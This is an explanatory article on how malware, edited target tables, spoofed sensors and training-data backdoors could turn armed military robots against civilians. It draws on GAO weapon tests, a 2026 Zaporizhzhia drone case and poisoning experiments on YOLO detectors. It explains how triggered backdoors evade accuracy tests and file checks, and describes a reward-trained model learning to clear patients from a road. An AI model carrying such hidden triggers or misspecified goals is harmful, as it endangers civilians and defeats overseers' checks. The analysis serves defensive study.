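# Preventing malware from turning armed military robots against civilians

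## How an armed robot decides who is a target

An armed military robot carries a weapon and uses sensors and software to do part of a soldier's or pilot's work. Some drive on tracks, some fly, and some are mounted in a fixed position beside a road or gate. People still steer many of them by remote control, but a growing number also run target identification software, which works out what a detected object or person is and whether it belongs to a class the robot may attack.

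Malware is software that someone places in a system without the owner's consent in order to change what the system does. Suppose an army fields a robot to protect people and intends it to spare civilians, but an attacker alters its software, model or stored data so that it identifies civilians as enemies. The robot still moves, aims and sends status reports as before. The military term for the result is an unintended engagement, which means force against persons or objects that the commander and the operators did not intend to attack.

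The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) traces this definition through the US Defense Department, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition is broad enough to include landmines and missile interceptors. A United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026 and added "identifying" before selecting and engaging. A robot that waits for a person to approve each shot falls outside both definitions, but a false identification can still do harm because that person usually works from the picture and label the software displays.

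### From the sensor to the shot

A hypothetical robot guards the gate of a field hospital. It stands on a fixed mount, carries a machine gun, and watches the last 50 metres of the approach road with a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. On an average day 500 people come up the road, of whom 480 are unarmed (patients, relatives, drivers, nurses) and 20 are armed (police, soldiers bringing in wounded comrades, the hospital's own relief guards). A real attack happens about once a year. These figures are invented and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

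The cameras turn light and heat into grids of numbers many times a second. A model, which is a trained neural network stored as a file of numbers, marks the regions of each grid that probably contain an object, a step engineers call detection. The model then gives each region a label from a fixed list of classes that the developers chose before training. If the list has no class for a man on crutches, the model will put him in whichever class his outline most resembles, or in none.

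With the label comes a confidence score. In one common design the model produces a raw score z for every class, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into fractions that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only three classes, and the man on crutches gets a raw score of 2 for "person with a weapon", 1 for "person without a weapon" and 0.1 for "vehicle". The software converts these scores to confidences of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If the developers set the threshold at 0.90, the software discards the label and waits for a better picture. If the first raw score had been 5, its confidence would have been 0.97 and the software would have kept the label. The confidence only compares one class with the others on the list, though people easily misread it as the probability that the man is hostile. It is a dependable probability that the label is right only if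 somebody has checked the scores against a large set of known cases.

Next the software looks up the label in the target table, a stored list of what the robot may do about each class. It then applies rules on place and time. The hospital robot may fire only into the 50 metres before the gate, and only while the guard commander has set it to armed. The next step is approval. According to UNIAN's *Мы создали монстра*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of reporting by The New York Times, advocates of this step want a trained person to assess every target, be able to call off a single strike, and have a button that shuts down the whole system. The summary also says that many Ukrainian systems with such a step are cheap, and that skilled programmers anywhere could copy and modify them. The last step is the firing circuit, which may have an interlock, a device or rule that blocks firing until a separate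 condition is met.

Weapons now in use in Ukraine have shorter chains. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology and so is not a neutral source, gave an example in Новини.LIVE's *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі*. He said an operator can task a Russian drone with finding a railway track, following it, detecting a train and attacking the locomotive. The model labels the track, train and locomotive, and a short list of instructions determines what the drone does with them. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, a Croatian report from June 2026, divides the same chain into three parts: recognition, choice of target, and terminal guidance, which steers the drone through the last stretch of flight. Beskrestnov said then that both sides were in early combat testing of models that choose the target themselves.

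### Where the protection sits

If the hospital robot is built on this pattern, its detector sorts pictures into classes, and a table entry determines whether each class of people is safe from the robot, which has no goal of protecting people.

| Class the software recognises | Entry in the hospital robot's target table |
|---|---|
| Person without a weapon | Never engage |
| Person with a weapon | Challenge by loudspeaker, track, ask the operator for permission to engage |
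| Hospital staff in marked clothing | Never engage |
| Ambulance | Never engage, signal the gate to open |
| Other vehicle | Challenge, ask the operator if it does not stop |

The robot multiplies four values, each of which is 1 if its condition is met and 0 if it is not. A is 1 if the table allows engagement of the class, C is 1 if the confidence passes the threshold, R is 1 if the rules on place and time hold, and H is 1 if the operator has approved. The robot fires when A × C × R × H = 1, so a single 0 prevents it from firing. A is always 0 for an unarmed person.

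If malware changes the first row of the table from "never engage" to the entry in the second row, the cameras and the model still work as before, and an engineer who measured the robot's recognition accuracy would find no fault. But correctly labeling a person as unarmed now makes that person a candidate target instead of protecting them. Before the change, if the model mistook one unarmed person in a thousand for an armed one, the software would put forward 480 ÷ 1,000 unarmed people a day, or about one every two days. After it, the software puts forward every unarmed person with a passing score, which is close to 480 a day, or about a thousand times as many. A more accurate detector makes this worse, since fewer civilians escape through a mistaken label.

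The place rule and the operator could still stop the robot from attacking, which is a good reason to have them. An attacker could also get this result by altering the threshold, the class names or the model itself instead of the table, and each change leaves a different trace.

A robot run by one general model has no table with rows such as "civilian: never engage". A single large network takes in the camera picture and a written instruction ("guard the gate, let patients through") and directly outputs movements. Whether the robot spares the patients depends on the instruction and on billions of numbers, none of which stands for a rule about civilians. This prevents an attacker from making civilians targets by changing one row, but it also prevents an inspector from reading the rules, which seems the larger loss. A reviewer can check a stored table against the approved one in a minute. With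 a general model, the reviewer can compare files to see whether anything has changed, but somebody has to test the approved model in many situations to learn how it behaves, and infer the rest. Designers can restore part of the older structure by putting separate rules on place, time and approval around the model, but the judgement about who is a civilian stays inside the network.

### Four things that look like tampering

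Someone watching from the road could not tell why a robot was shooting at patients. The possible causes call for different remedies, and several of these causes do not involve malware.

When an armed robot mistakes a civilian for a target, the cause will most often be a recognition error. At dusk, for example, it might classify a man on crutches as an armed person with a confidence of 0.97, even though no one has interfered with the system. These errors tend to occur in bad light, at odd angles and with objects that were rare in the training pictures. Better data and stricter thresholds reduce them. Tampering with the table, by contrast, causes failures on easy cases in broad daylight.

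An attacker can also deceive the sensor by changing the scene in front of the camera or the signal that reaches it, without altering the software. This can also kill people, but an inspector who compares every file on the robot with the approved version will find no differences, and the false labels stop once the deceptive object or signal is gone.

A robot's owner may also order attacks on civilians. The robot is uncorrupted in that case, since the table contains what the owner wanted and any approval mark on it is genuine. Matthew Rosenquist, a security strategist, argues in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) that the gravest danger of these weapons is governments deliberately using them against civilians. He may well be right. Safeguards against malware don't prevent this, because they only stop others from changing the owner's settings.

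The failure hardest to distinguish from an attack is a model that learned the wrong goal in training. If developers train the hospital robot in simulation and reward it whenever the road near the gate is free of intruders, the model may learn to do whatever empties the road of people, including patients, and do so competently and consistently. No attacker is involved, but an attacker who altered the training data could produce a model that behaves in much the same way, and the two model files might show no sign of tampering. The two cases differ in the history of the training data, specifically who supplied it and whether anyone changed it on purpose.

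An outsider can conclude little from the damage about why a drone hit a particular target, as a 2025 case shows. Seven Russian drones with onboard image recognition struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, hitting civilian vehicles near a postal centre and people at a market. Lrytas' *Daugėja ženklų, kad rusai ėmėsi itin pavojingų dronų kūrimo* (2025), a Lithuanian report that draws on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, left open whether the Russians had chosen these targets deliberately, perhaps to train the software, or whether the software had misidentified them. Nobody suggested tampering, but the wreckage could not have shown whether it had occurred without the files from inside the drones.

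### Who counts as a civilian

The law of armed conflict casts doubt on the assumption behind all this, that a label can capture who is a civilian. Its rule of distinction requires warring parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few associated groups, such as militias that fight alongside them. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected, although they are not civilians. Some military powers, including the United States, have not joined the protocol, but the rule of distinction binds them as customary law.

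Whether someone is a lawful target depends on which group they belong to, what they are doing and when. A camera image gives some evidence of these, but often not much. Over a year the hospital robot will meet 20 × 365 = 7,300 armed arrivals and one attack, so even a detector that recognised weapons perfectly would be almost no help in identifying an attacker. The 7,300 include a policeman, a farmer with a shotgun, and a wounded enemy soldier who still has his rifle slung over his shoulder but whom the law forbids anyone to shoot. The detector would also miss lawful targets who carry no weapon. A woman using a phone may look the same on camera whether she is calling her brother or directing artillery fire onto the hospital, though directing fire would make her a lawful target for as long as she did it.

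Objects raise the same difficulty. Beskrestnov told Новини.LIVE that Russian drones can recognise a warehouse by its appearance and the lorries parked near it. Those cues may be enough to find a warehouse, but they cannot distinguish an ammunition store from a food depot.

The robot guarding the hospital has a narrower task than most armed robots. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 lets a medical unit keep armed staff or sentries, who may use their weapons to defend themselves and the wounded in their care. The drafters had human sentries in mind, and whether a machine can fill the post is an open question. If it can, its lawful job is to respond to an attack on the hospital, which does not include firing on enemy soldiers who are merely passing along the road. Its entry in the table should therefore not be based on the label "enemy soldier", even when that label is correct, and the label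 "person with a weapon" should only lead it to call a human.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Weapons that choose their own targets have been used in select instances but not widely, according to activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report on the Geneva weapons talks. Claims from Ukraine suggest wider use. Dozens of Ukrainian units use one autonomous drone model, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), and Beskrestnov counts dozens of attacks a day near Zaporizhzhia by Russian Molniya drones with image navigation or recognition. But such counts use "autonomous" broadly, and in many of these drones an operator picks the target and the software only tracks it during the final approach.

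One attack that has been studied more closely took place on the evening of 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported the regional administration's first count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, and did not mention AI. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

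Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, lists the reasons Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had chosen the final target. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers for robotics and computer vision that cost a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so the experts could examine stored terrain images, which the drone could use to hold its course, and code that showed the classes of object it would recognise and attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* says these included propane tanks, and *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, adds petrol pumps.

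On this reading, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and its software chose the target there, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a building next to the station and blew up against the wall.

The evidence is strongest for the hardware. Reporters photographed modules in two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. Nvidia's confirmation covers only the computer, so the evidence about its code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war and some of whom the reports do not name. The missing antennas prove little on their own, as Rzeczpospolita points out, because a drone on a pre-programmed route needs none either. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov had already described a Molniya with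 only a camera and a computer days before the attack. It is also somewhat unclear which evidence came from which wreck. ČT24 says the fatal drone survived in unexpectedly good condition, while Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the Times article.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) shows that the headlines calling the attack a first were based on what experts said. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more careful than most who quoted her. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said that if the findings hold up, the attack is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine runs similar tests against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and its former defence minister said that they had killed no civilians, according to Digital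 Trends.

None of these accounts reports malware, and the attack is not an example of a protective robot turned on the people it guarded. If the investigators are right, the class list held what the drone's makers had put there, so the case is closest to that of an owner who aims at civilian objects. The software was looking for a tank and did not mistake the three people standing near the wall for enemies. The wreckage shows that the weapon had almost the whole chain on one cheap computer, no approval step, and a target list that strangers could open and read. The investigators did not report whether the drone checked its files before launch, which would determine whether strangers could also have changed the list and flown the drone again.

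## Ways target identification could be corrupted, and what has happened so far

Someone who captures an unencrypted module can read a class list like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone. Making a working robot attack the wrong people is harder, because the attacker has to change something the robot will use on its next mission, and the owner has to miss the change.

Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked* reports that Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, a US think tank, described a hypothetical change of this kind at a conference on the future of war. He called it "ultimate co-option" and gave the example of "recoding all American systems as Chinese systems". This is close to editing a target table, because the weapon would recognise an American vehicle as accurately as before but would then attack it. Singer thought a computer would follow such an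 order where a human would question it.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives a fuller list: tricked sensors, tampered training data and corrupted data streams. Vignard expects opponents to try to make autonomous weapons misclassify their targets. Adding the robot's stored settings and the operator's screen brings the total to six main routes.

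### Six routes

| Route | What changes | Access it presupposes | How it would show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited target table | What the robot may do about a class, such as unarmed people | Permission to write to the robot's settings, directly or through an update | The table differs from the approved copy; requests to fire jump | Attacks on civilians, or missed targets if the edit protects an enemy class |
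| Replaced model file | The labels the software gives to people and objects | Permission to write to the robot, or to the store its updates come from | The file differs from the approved copy; accuracy may change | Either |
| Poisoned training data | What the model learns before anyone approves it | A hand in collecting, labelling or storing the data, and none in the robot itself | Every file matches, because the developers approved the corrupted model; tests may turn up odd errors | Either |
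| Altered threshold or no-strike list | How sure the software must be, or which places the robot must leave alone | The same as for the target table | The settings differ from the approved copy; the robot acts on doubtful labels or at listed places | Civilians at risk from a lower threshold or shorter list; missed targets from the reverse |
| False sensor or position data | The scene or signal that reaches the robot | Presence nearby or within radio range, with no access to the software | Every file matches; sensors disagree; the fault ends with the false signal | Mostly missed or misplaced attacks, sometimes attacks on civilians |
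| Falsified operator display | What the person approving a shot sees | Access to the operator's terminal or its link to the robot | The screen differs from the robot's own recordings | Civilians at risk if the operator trusts the screen; missed targets if it hides an attacker |

The hospital robot fires only when table permission (A), confidence (C), the rules on place and time (R) and operator approval (H) are all 1, so an attacker who wants it to shoot a patient must change every 0 to a 1. When an unarmed patient approaches the gate and the guard commander has armed the robot, C and R are normally already 1, but A is 0 because the table protects unarmed people, and H is 0 because nobody has approved a shot.

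Editing the table changes A to 1. A replaced or poisoned model also changes A to 1, by classifying the patient as armed so that the software looks up the row for armed people. H stays at 0 in both cases, so the attacker also needs the operator to make a mistake. If the robot has no approval step, one edited row could be enough to make it attack the patient.

Altering the threshold has a weaker effect and is harder to notice. If somebody lowered it from 0.90 to 0.60, the labels and the table would stay the same, but the robot would treat the man on crutches, who scored 0.66, as armed and request permission to fire. The change endangers only unarmed people whom the model misclassifies as armed with scores between 0.60 and 0.90. They may be a small share of the 480 unarmed arrivals a day, and each false request would look to the operator like an ordinary recognition error.

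False position data affects R and can be supplied without malware. Singer counted this as hacking, and said that the US Department of Homeland Security and college students had both changed a drone's GPS location with relative ease. If a mobile robot may fire only inside a marked zone, a false signal that shifts its calculated position by a kilometre may lead it to place a market outside the zone inside it. The robot still needs A and H to be 1 before it fires, so it is more likely to guard the wrong street than to shoot a shopper. A weapon that strikes whatever stands at a set of coordinates lacks the A and H checks.

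Deceiving the camera is more dangerous because it changes the label itself. In Vignard's example, an adversary alters the input to a driverless car's network so that it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The adversary tries to keep the change small enough that a person would still see an ordinary stop sign, so an operator looking at the same picture would have a fair chance of catching the error if the software shows the picture and not just the label.

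A falsified display on its own can mislead the operator only about people the table already allows the robot to engage, because A is 0 for unarmed people whatever the screen shows. At the hospital, these are the 20 armed arrivals a day. A falsified display would do far more harm together with an edited table, because the edit would raise A for unarmed people and the false picture would raise H by misleading the operator.

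Most of these routes require access that few people have. Olejnik, in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece first published in Wired, argues that weapons almost certainly contain serious flaws but that these are hard to reach. According to a report he cites from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, weapon designers leave few openings and use unusual technology. A small robot made from commercial parts is probably less protected. Vignard warns that armies that adopt civilian components often have to add military-grade security afterwards, and that any bought-in part may contain an accidental or deliberate weakness.

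Isolation has limits too. In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019), Paul Théron of the defence company Thales and Alexander Kott of the US Army's research laboratory write that enemies might reach autonomous military machines through the supply chain, through maintenance contractors and staff, or through the connections a machine makes before and after a mission. A robot that keeps radio silence in the field still has to receive its maps, tables and updates somewhere, and the connection used to load them can also load a wrong table.

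### Corruption that waits

If an edited table took effect at once, the hospital robot would ask its operator about nearly 500 people a day instead of 20, and most of them would be visibly carrying nothing. Even an inattentive operator should notice that on the first morning, and so should the guard commander.

An attacker who understands this would want the corruption to stay dormant until it was needed. Vignard describes a cyber operation "lying in wait" in a weapon and then starting without warning. In a robot, this could be malware that leaves the table unchanged until a chosen event, or it could be a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen pattern or condition, called the trigger, is present. Researchers have planted backdoors in experiments by poisoning training data.

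An inspector can find dormant malware before it acts by comparing the robot's files with the approved version, because the malware adds or alters a file. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that entered through the training data, because the backdoor is part of the approved model.

Ordinary accuracy tests are also poor at catching it. Suppose developers try the hospital robot's model on 10,000 pictures. If a constant fault spoils one picture in a hundred, they will see about 100 failures and start asking questions. If the fault needs a trigger that turns up by chance in one picture in a million, the probability that the test contains it even once is

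1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. Since the attacker chooses the trigger, it can be rarer still. A larger random test helps only a little.

Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because each month gives the owner another chance to retrain the model or replace the file, which may remove the planted behaviour. But owners can be slow to find and fix flaws. Vignard cites the Heartbleed bug, which existed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it, and an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before they are found and fixed. Heartbleed was a programming mistake that nobody was trying to hide. Vignard is especially worried about autonomous weapons that stay out for long periods without communications, because their operators would have no good way to tell whether they were still working as intended, and an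 adversary would have longer to look for a way in.

### What testers did to American weapons

Much of the public evidence about break-ins to weapons comes from tests that the weapons' owners requested. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It draws on test reports from 2012 to 2017 for American weapons, most of them still in development, and on interviews with people at the testing organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine weapon programmes. The report lists missile targeting among the functions that an attacker might compromise through software.

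In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time, and could manipulate the system. A different team displayed a message on users' screens with instructions to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams copied, changed or deleted data. The testers mostly used simple tools, and weak passwords were a common problem.

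Someone who can change a weapon's stored data may be able to change a target table or threshold, and someone who controls the operator's terminal may be able to falsify what it displays. The tests therefore demonstrated roughly the access needed to corrupt target identification in these ways, but not the corruption itself. GAO withheld the names of the systems for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had target identification software. None of the published examples describes a tester making a weapon pick the wrong target.

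Some systems did better. One kept out remote users, who have neither an account nor physical access, but not insiders, who have both, or "near-siders", who can touch the equipment but aren't authorised to use it. The military's example of a near-sider is a visitor touring a ship. The distinction matters for the hospital robot because it stands beside a public road and needs regular maintenance.

I would put more weight on what happened after the testers got in.

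One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing, and operators missed another team that was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to interrupt its work, the operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for it. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but users had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. In several tests, the system logs recorded the intrusion, but nobody read them.

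Recognition software would give operators a similar reason to dismiss errors. If a robot mistakes an unarmed person for an armed one every two days, its operators learn to treat a false request as routine. Vignard makes a related point about learning systems, which sometimes do surprising things that turn out to be clever. People who get used to such surprises lose one cue that something has gone wrong.

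Officials from some of the weapon programmes thought the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. The testing organisations and the NSA replied that an enemy has other advantages. A determined adversary could spend months or years on an attack, whereas most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. This reply seems stronger for a state attacker, while the programme officials' objection has some force for a small armed group. One testing official also told GAO that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, which is a good reason not to make too much of the one-hour break-in.

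GAO cautions that each example applies to one system and that a programme may fix a flaw before soldiers receive the weapon. However, it also found that one programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but for some reason had not put it in place, and they blamed the contractor. The tests also left out counterfeit parts, and in at least one case the testers could not test the contractor's corporate network, so the results provide little evidence about corruption introduced through suppliers.

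### Since 2018

American practice has improved, though unevenly. GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that the programmes it examined had done or planned more security testing during development than earlier ones. But three of the five had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract lists, so an army that wants a protected target table has to ask for one in the contract and specify how it will check the result.

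GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to write guidance on this. The Army published its guidance in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said the Navy and Marine Corps guidance should be ready by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO's recommendation.

More recently, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, rated 12 systems on survivability, meaning their ability to withstand attack, including cyberattack. Six passed, four failed and two passed in part, and the office attributed the shortfalls mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed.

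The rise from 30 to 50 per cent is encouraging but rests on very few systems. If the true pass rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The office also tests a different mix of weapons each year, and some networks and subsystems were still off-limits to its testers. It recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", the facilities where the military develops its software. A corrupted model or update introduced there could reach a whole fleet, before any robot has been built to test.

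The office has also lost staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts that followed a May 2025 order from the Secretary of Defense had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with undocumented shortcomings. The finding covers testing in general, but security testing depends on the same oversight.

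All of this concerns one country that publishes an unusual amount about its own failures. Olejnik thinks other countries' weapons probably have similar weaknesses. His view is plausible because they use similar computers, but he infers it from experience and has no comparable test reports to cite.

### From sabotage to civilian targets

The best-known precedent outside the testing programmes is Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Vignard records that it destroyed numerous centrifuges by making them spin out of control. The attack showed that software can make machinery cause physical destruction against its owner's wishes.

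Stuxnet is a weaker precedent for a robot that attacks civilians, because its attacker wanted to break centrifuges, which don't identify anything. Someone who wants a guard robot to shoot patients needs it to keep seeing, aiming and firing properly while applying the wrong rule about who is a target. Changing that rule may take less engineering than wrecking a centrifuge, but witnesses will see the result and immediately start looking for a cause.

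Attackers may also have targeted weapons themselves. Olejnik quotes the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion". Malicious insertion means slipping a harmful component or piece of code into a system before its owner receives it. The remark is unconfirmed, and the quotation does not specify which weapons were involved or what the insertion would have made them do. It is a reason to inspect suppliers, but it is poor evidence about attacks on target identification.

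Vignard asks her readers to imagine somebody subverting an autonomous weapon so that it attacks civilians, but she does not report that this has happened. It is hard to say how reassuring this is. Olejnik complains that militaries rarely disclose even the vulnerabilities they find, and an army has reasons to keep quiet about a weapon that an enemy has altered. But if the weapon has killed civilians, the army also has a reason to claim tampering, because that shifts the blame. A public claim of tampering therefore needs evidence from the robot's files, and the lack of a claim does not show that nobody altered them.

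### One flaw in many robots

Robots of one type share their software, so they can all make the same mistake, whereas human guards make mistakes separately. Vignard observes that a flaw in code used across many systems exists in all of them, and that people may take longer to notice it in autonomous weapons because the operators are further away and interact with them less. She also quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote in 2016 that greater complexity can make vulnerabilities harder to identify and correct.

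Sharing a target table lets an attacker corrupt many robots at once. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an army owns 200 hospital robots, and an attacker who works on them separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting any one of them in a year. On average the attacker corrupts 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 robots a year, and the chance of corrupting two or more in the same year is under 2 per cent. If all 200 instead take their target table from a single update, and the attacker has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting that, the average is still 0.2 robots a year, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 200 are corrupted together. At 480 unarmed arrivals per gate each day, they would then put forward 96,000 people a day as targets.

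Anyone who judges the risk by the expected number of failures alone will miss this difference. The calculation also understates the risk, because an attacker has reason to put far more effort into compromising an update that reaches 200 robots than a single robot.

The army can also concentrate its own effort on the update, and guarding one release well is easier than guarding 200 machines in 200 places. The first robot to behave oddly would warn the army about the rest, unless the corruption stayed dormant until a shared trigger activated it. Buying several different designs would limit the spread, but Vignard notes that different systems are harder to integrate and may interact in unforeseen ways. It may not be a realistic choice for a small army with one supplier.

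### Why an attacker would want this, and with what means

There are easier ways to stop a robot than corrupting its target identification. Jamming its communications requires no access to its software. An intruder with access can spy, and may do so for a long time. According to GAO, the thieves who took millions of personnel records from the US government's personnel office were in its networks for at least 14 months. An intruder can also disable the robot just before an attack, for an immediate military gain. Théron and Kott expect enemies to "disable or disturb" autonomous machines, and do not single out attacks on civilians.

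In *Britain is racing to build killer drones*, Hellander ranks the threats in much the same way. He calls drones turned back on their operators the worst case, and also warns that attackers could steal sensitive information and disable defences. He has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, because he runs a company that sells infrastructure for training AI models and he recommends the kind of approach it offers.

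Still, an attack on civilians could discredit the robots and their owner, which jamming cannot do. Vignard expects it to cause a "debilitating loss of trust", and thinks the owner might ground a whole class of weapons while investigators determined whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or a cyberattack. An enemy could then remove hundreds of robots from service by corrupting a few. The attack could also make the owner look like a war criminal to its allies and to the people it claims to protect.

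The plan has two weaknesses. First, it uses up the attacker's access, because a massacre is sure to make the owner look for the secret flaw, which loses its value once discovered. Second, the plan works best if people blame the owner, and the blame may shift once investigators find that someone altered a table, although a sceptical public might take a true account of hacking for an excuse. It therefore seems that most attackers would usually do better to use the same access to spy on the robots or disable them. The exceptions would be attackers who want the atrocity itself, or who value the political damage more than anything they could learn by staying hidden.

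Defenders cannot rely much on this preference, because the access needed for spying overlaps with the access needed for tampering. GAO's testers could often change or delete the data they could copy. An intruder who entered a maintenance network to read a robot's target table might later be ordered to edit it, and the owner would have little time to notice that the intruder's purpose had changed.

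Breaking in has also required less and less skill for years. Vignard describes a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines had to find and repair software flaws within seconds, a job that usually took months, while looking for weaknesses in their opponents. The contest marks an early stage of automated attack. The Pentagon later hired the team behind the winning machine to search for flaws in military software, so the technique serves defenders too.

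In 2019, Théron and Kott predicted malware that would find its own targets inside a military system and plan its own attacks. They proposed fighting it with defensive software agents running in the same systems, but estimated that these were at least 10 to 15 years away from daily military use, which means 2029 at the earliest.

Attack tools also spread by copying. Vignard gives the example of EternalBlue, which a government agency developed and a hacking group stole and leaked. In 2017 it became part of WannaCry, which locked people's computers for ransom. A tool like that targets common commercial software, so it would probably be useless against the unusual computers in an older missile. It is more dangerous to robots that run the same operating systems and open-source code as civilian machines.

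## Checking training data and models for planted behaviour

Comparing files cannot reveal a backdoor that came from the training data, so developers have to look for it earlier, in the training pictures and the network itself.

### Why the test scores stay good

A model with a backdoor has learned the job its developers wanted, plus a rule to produce an output the attacker chose when a trigger appears. The rule has no effect on ordinary test pictures, so the model scores about as well on them as a clean one.

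Suppose the hospital robot's developers show its model 3,000 ordinary pictures of civilians and it labels none of them as armed. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest error rate that would still produce it 5 per cent of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 per cent, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. With 480 unarmed arrivals a day, that still allows one false label about every two days. The bound also applies only to pictures like the 3,000. A model that mislabelled every civilian seen with the trigger would get the same perfect score. Testing 30,000 pictures would tighten the bound to 0.01 per cent and leave the trigger just as untested.

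An attacker may not need a trigger if the developers check only overall accuracy. If civilians with stretchers make up 2 per cent of the test pictures, a model that mislabels all of them loses at most 2 percentage points. A score of 95 per cent would fall to 93 at worst, and developers could easily put that down to chance. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, gives the general rule that making a model fail on one class lowers its overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data. The rule assumes that accuracy on the other classes stays the same.

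Counting errors separately for each class exposes this attack, because the score for stretcher-bearers drops to zero. But the test set must contain enough pictures of each rare class. If stretcher-bearers make up 2 per cent of a test set of 10,000 pictures, they appear in 200, and classifying all 200 correctly only rules out error rates above about 1.5 per cent.

### Two experiments with very different numbers

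Published estimates of how much training data an attacker must corrupt run from under 1 per cent to 40 per cent.

The high figure comes from a team that in 2025 assembled MilCivVeh, a collection of 1,456 pictures with 2,438 labelled vehicles in three classes (civilian car, military truck and military tank). The researchers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled those pictures "military truck". They then trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. They counted an attack as successful when the detector labelled a patched test picture as a military truck, an error that could lead a weapon to target a civilian car.

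The ranges in the table cover nine patch sizes. F1, measured here on clean pictures, is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both wrong and missed labels.

| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | Successful attacks | F1 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
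| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attack worked about half the time at best, and by then it had reduced ordinary accuracy so much that any routine test would have revealed a problem. The detectors also mislabelled many pictures that had no patch, often as frequently as the patched ones, so the wrong labels in the training data may have caused most of the errors, rather than a backdoor triggered by the patch. The same attack had done better in its original publication, where poisoning 30 per cent of the data gave success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two large public datasets.

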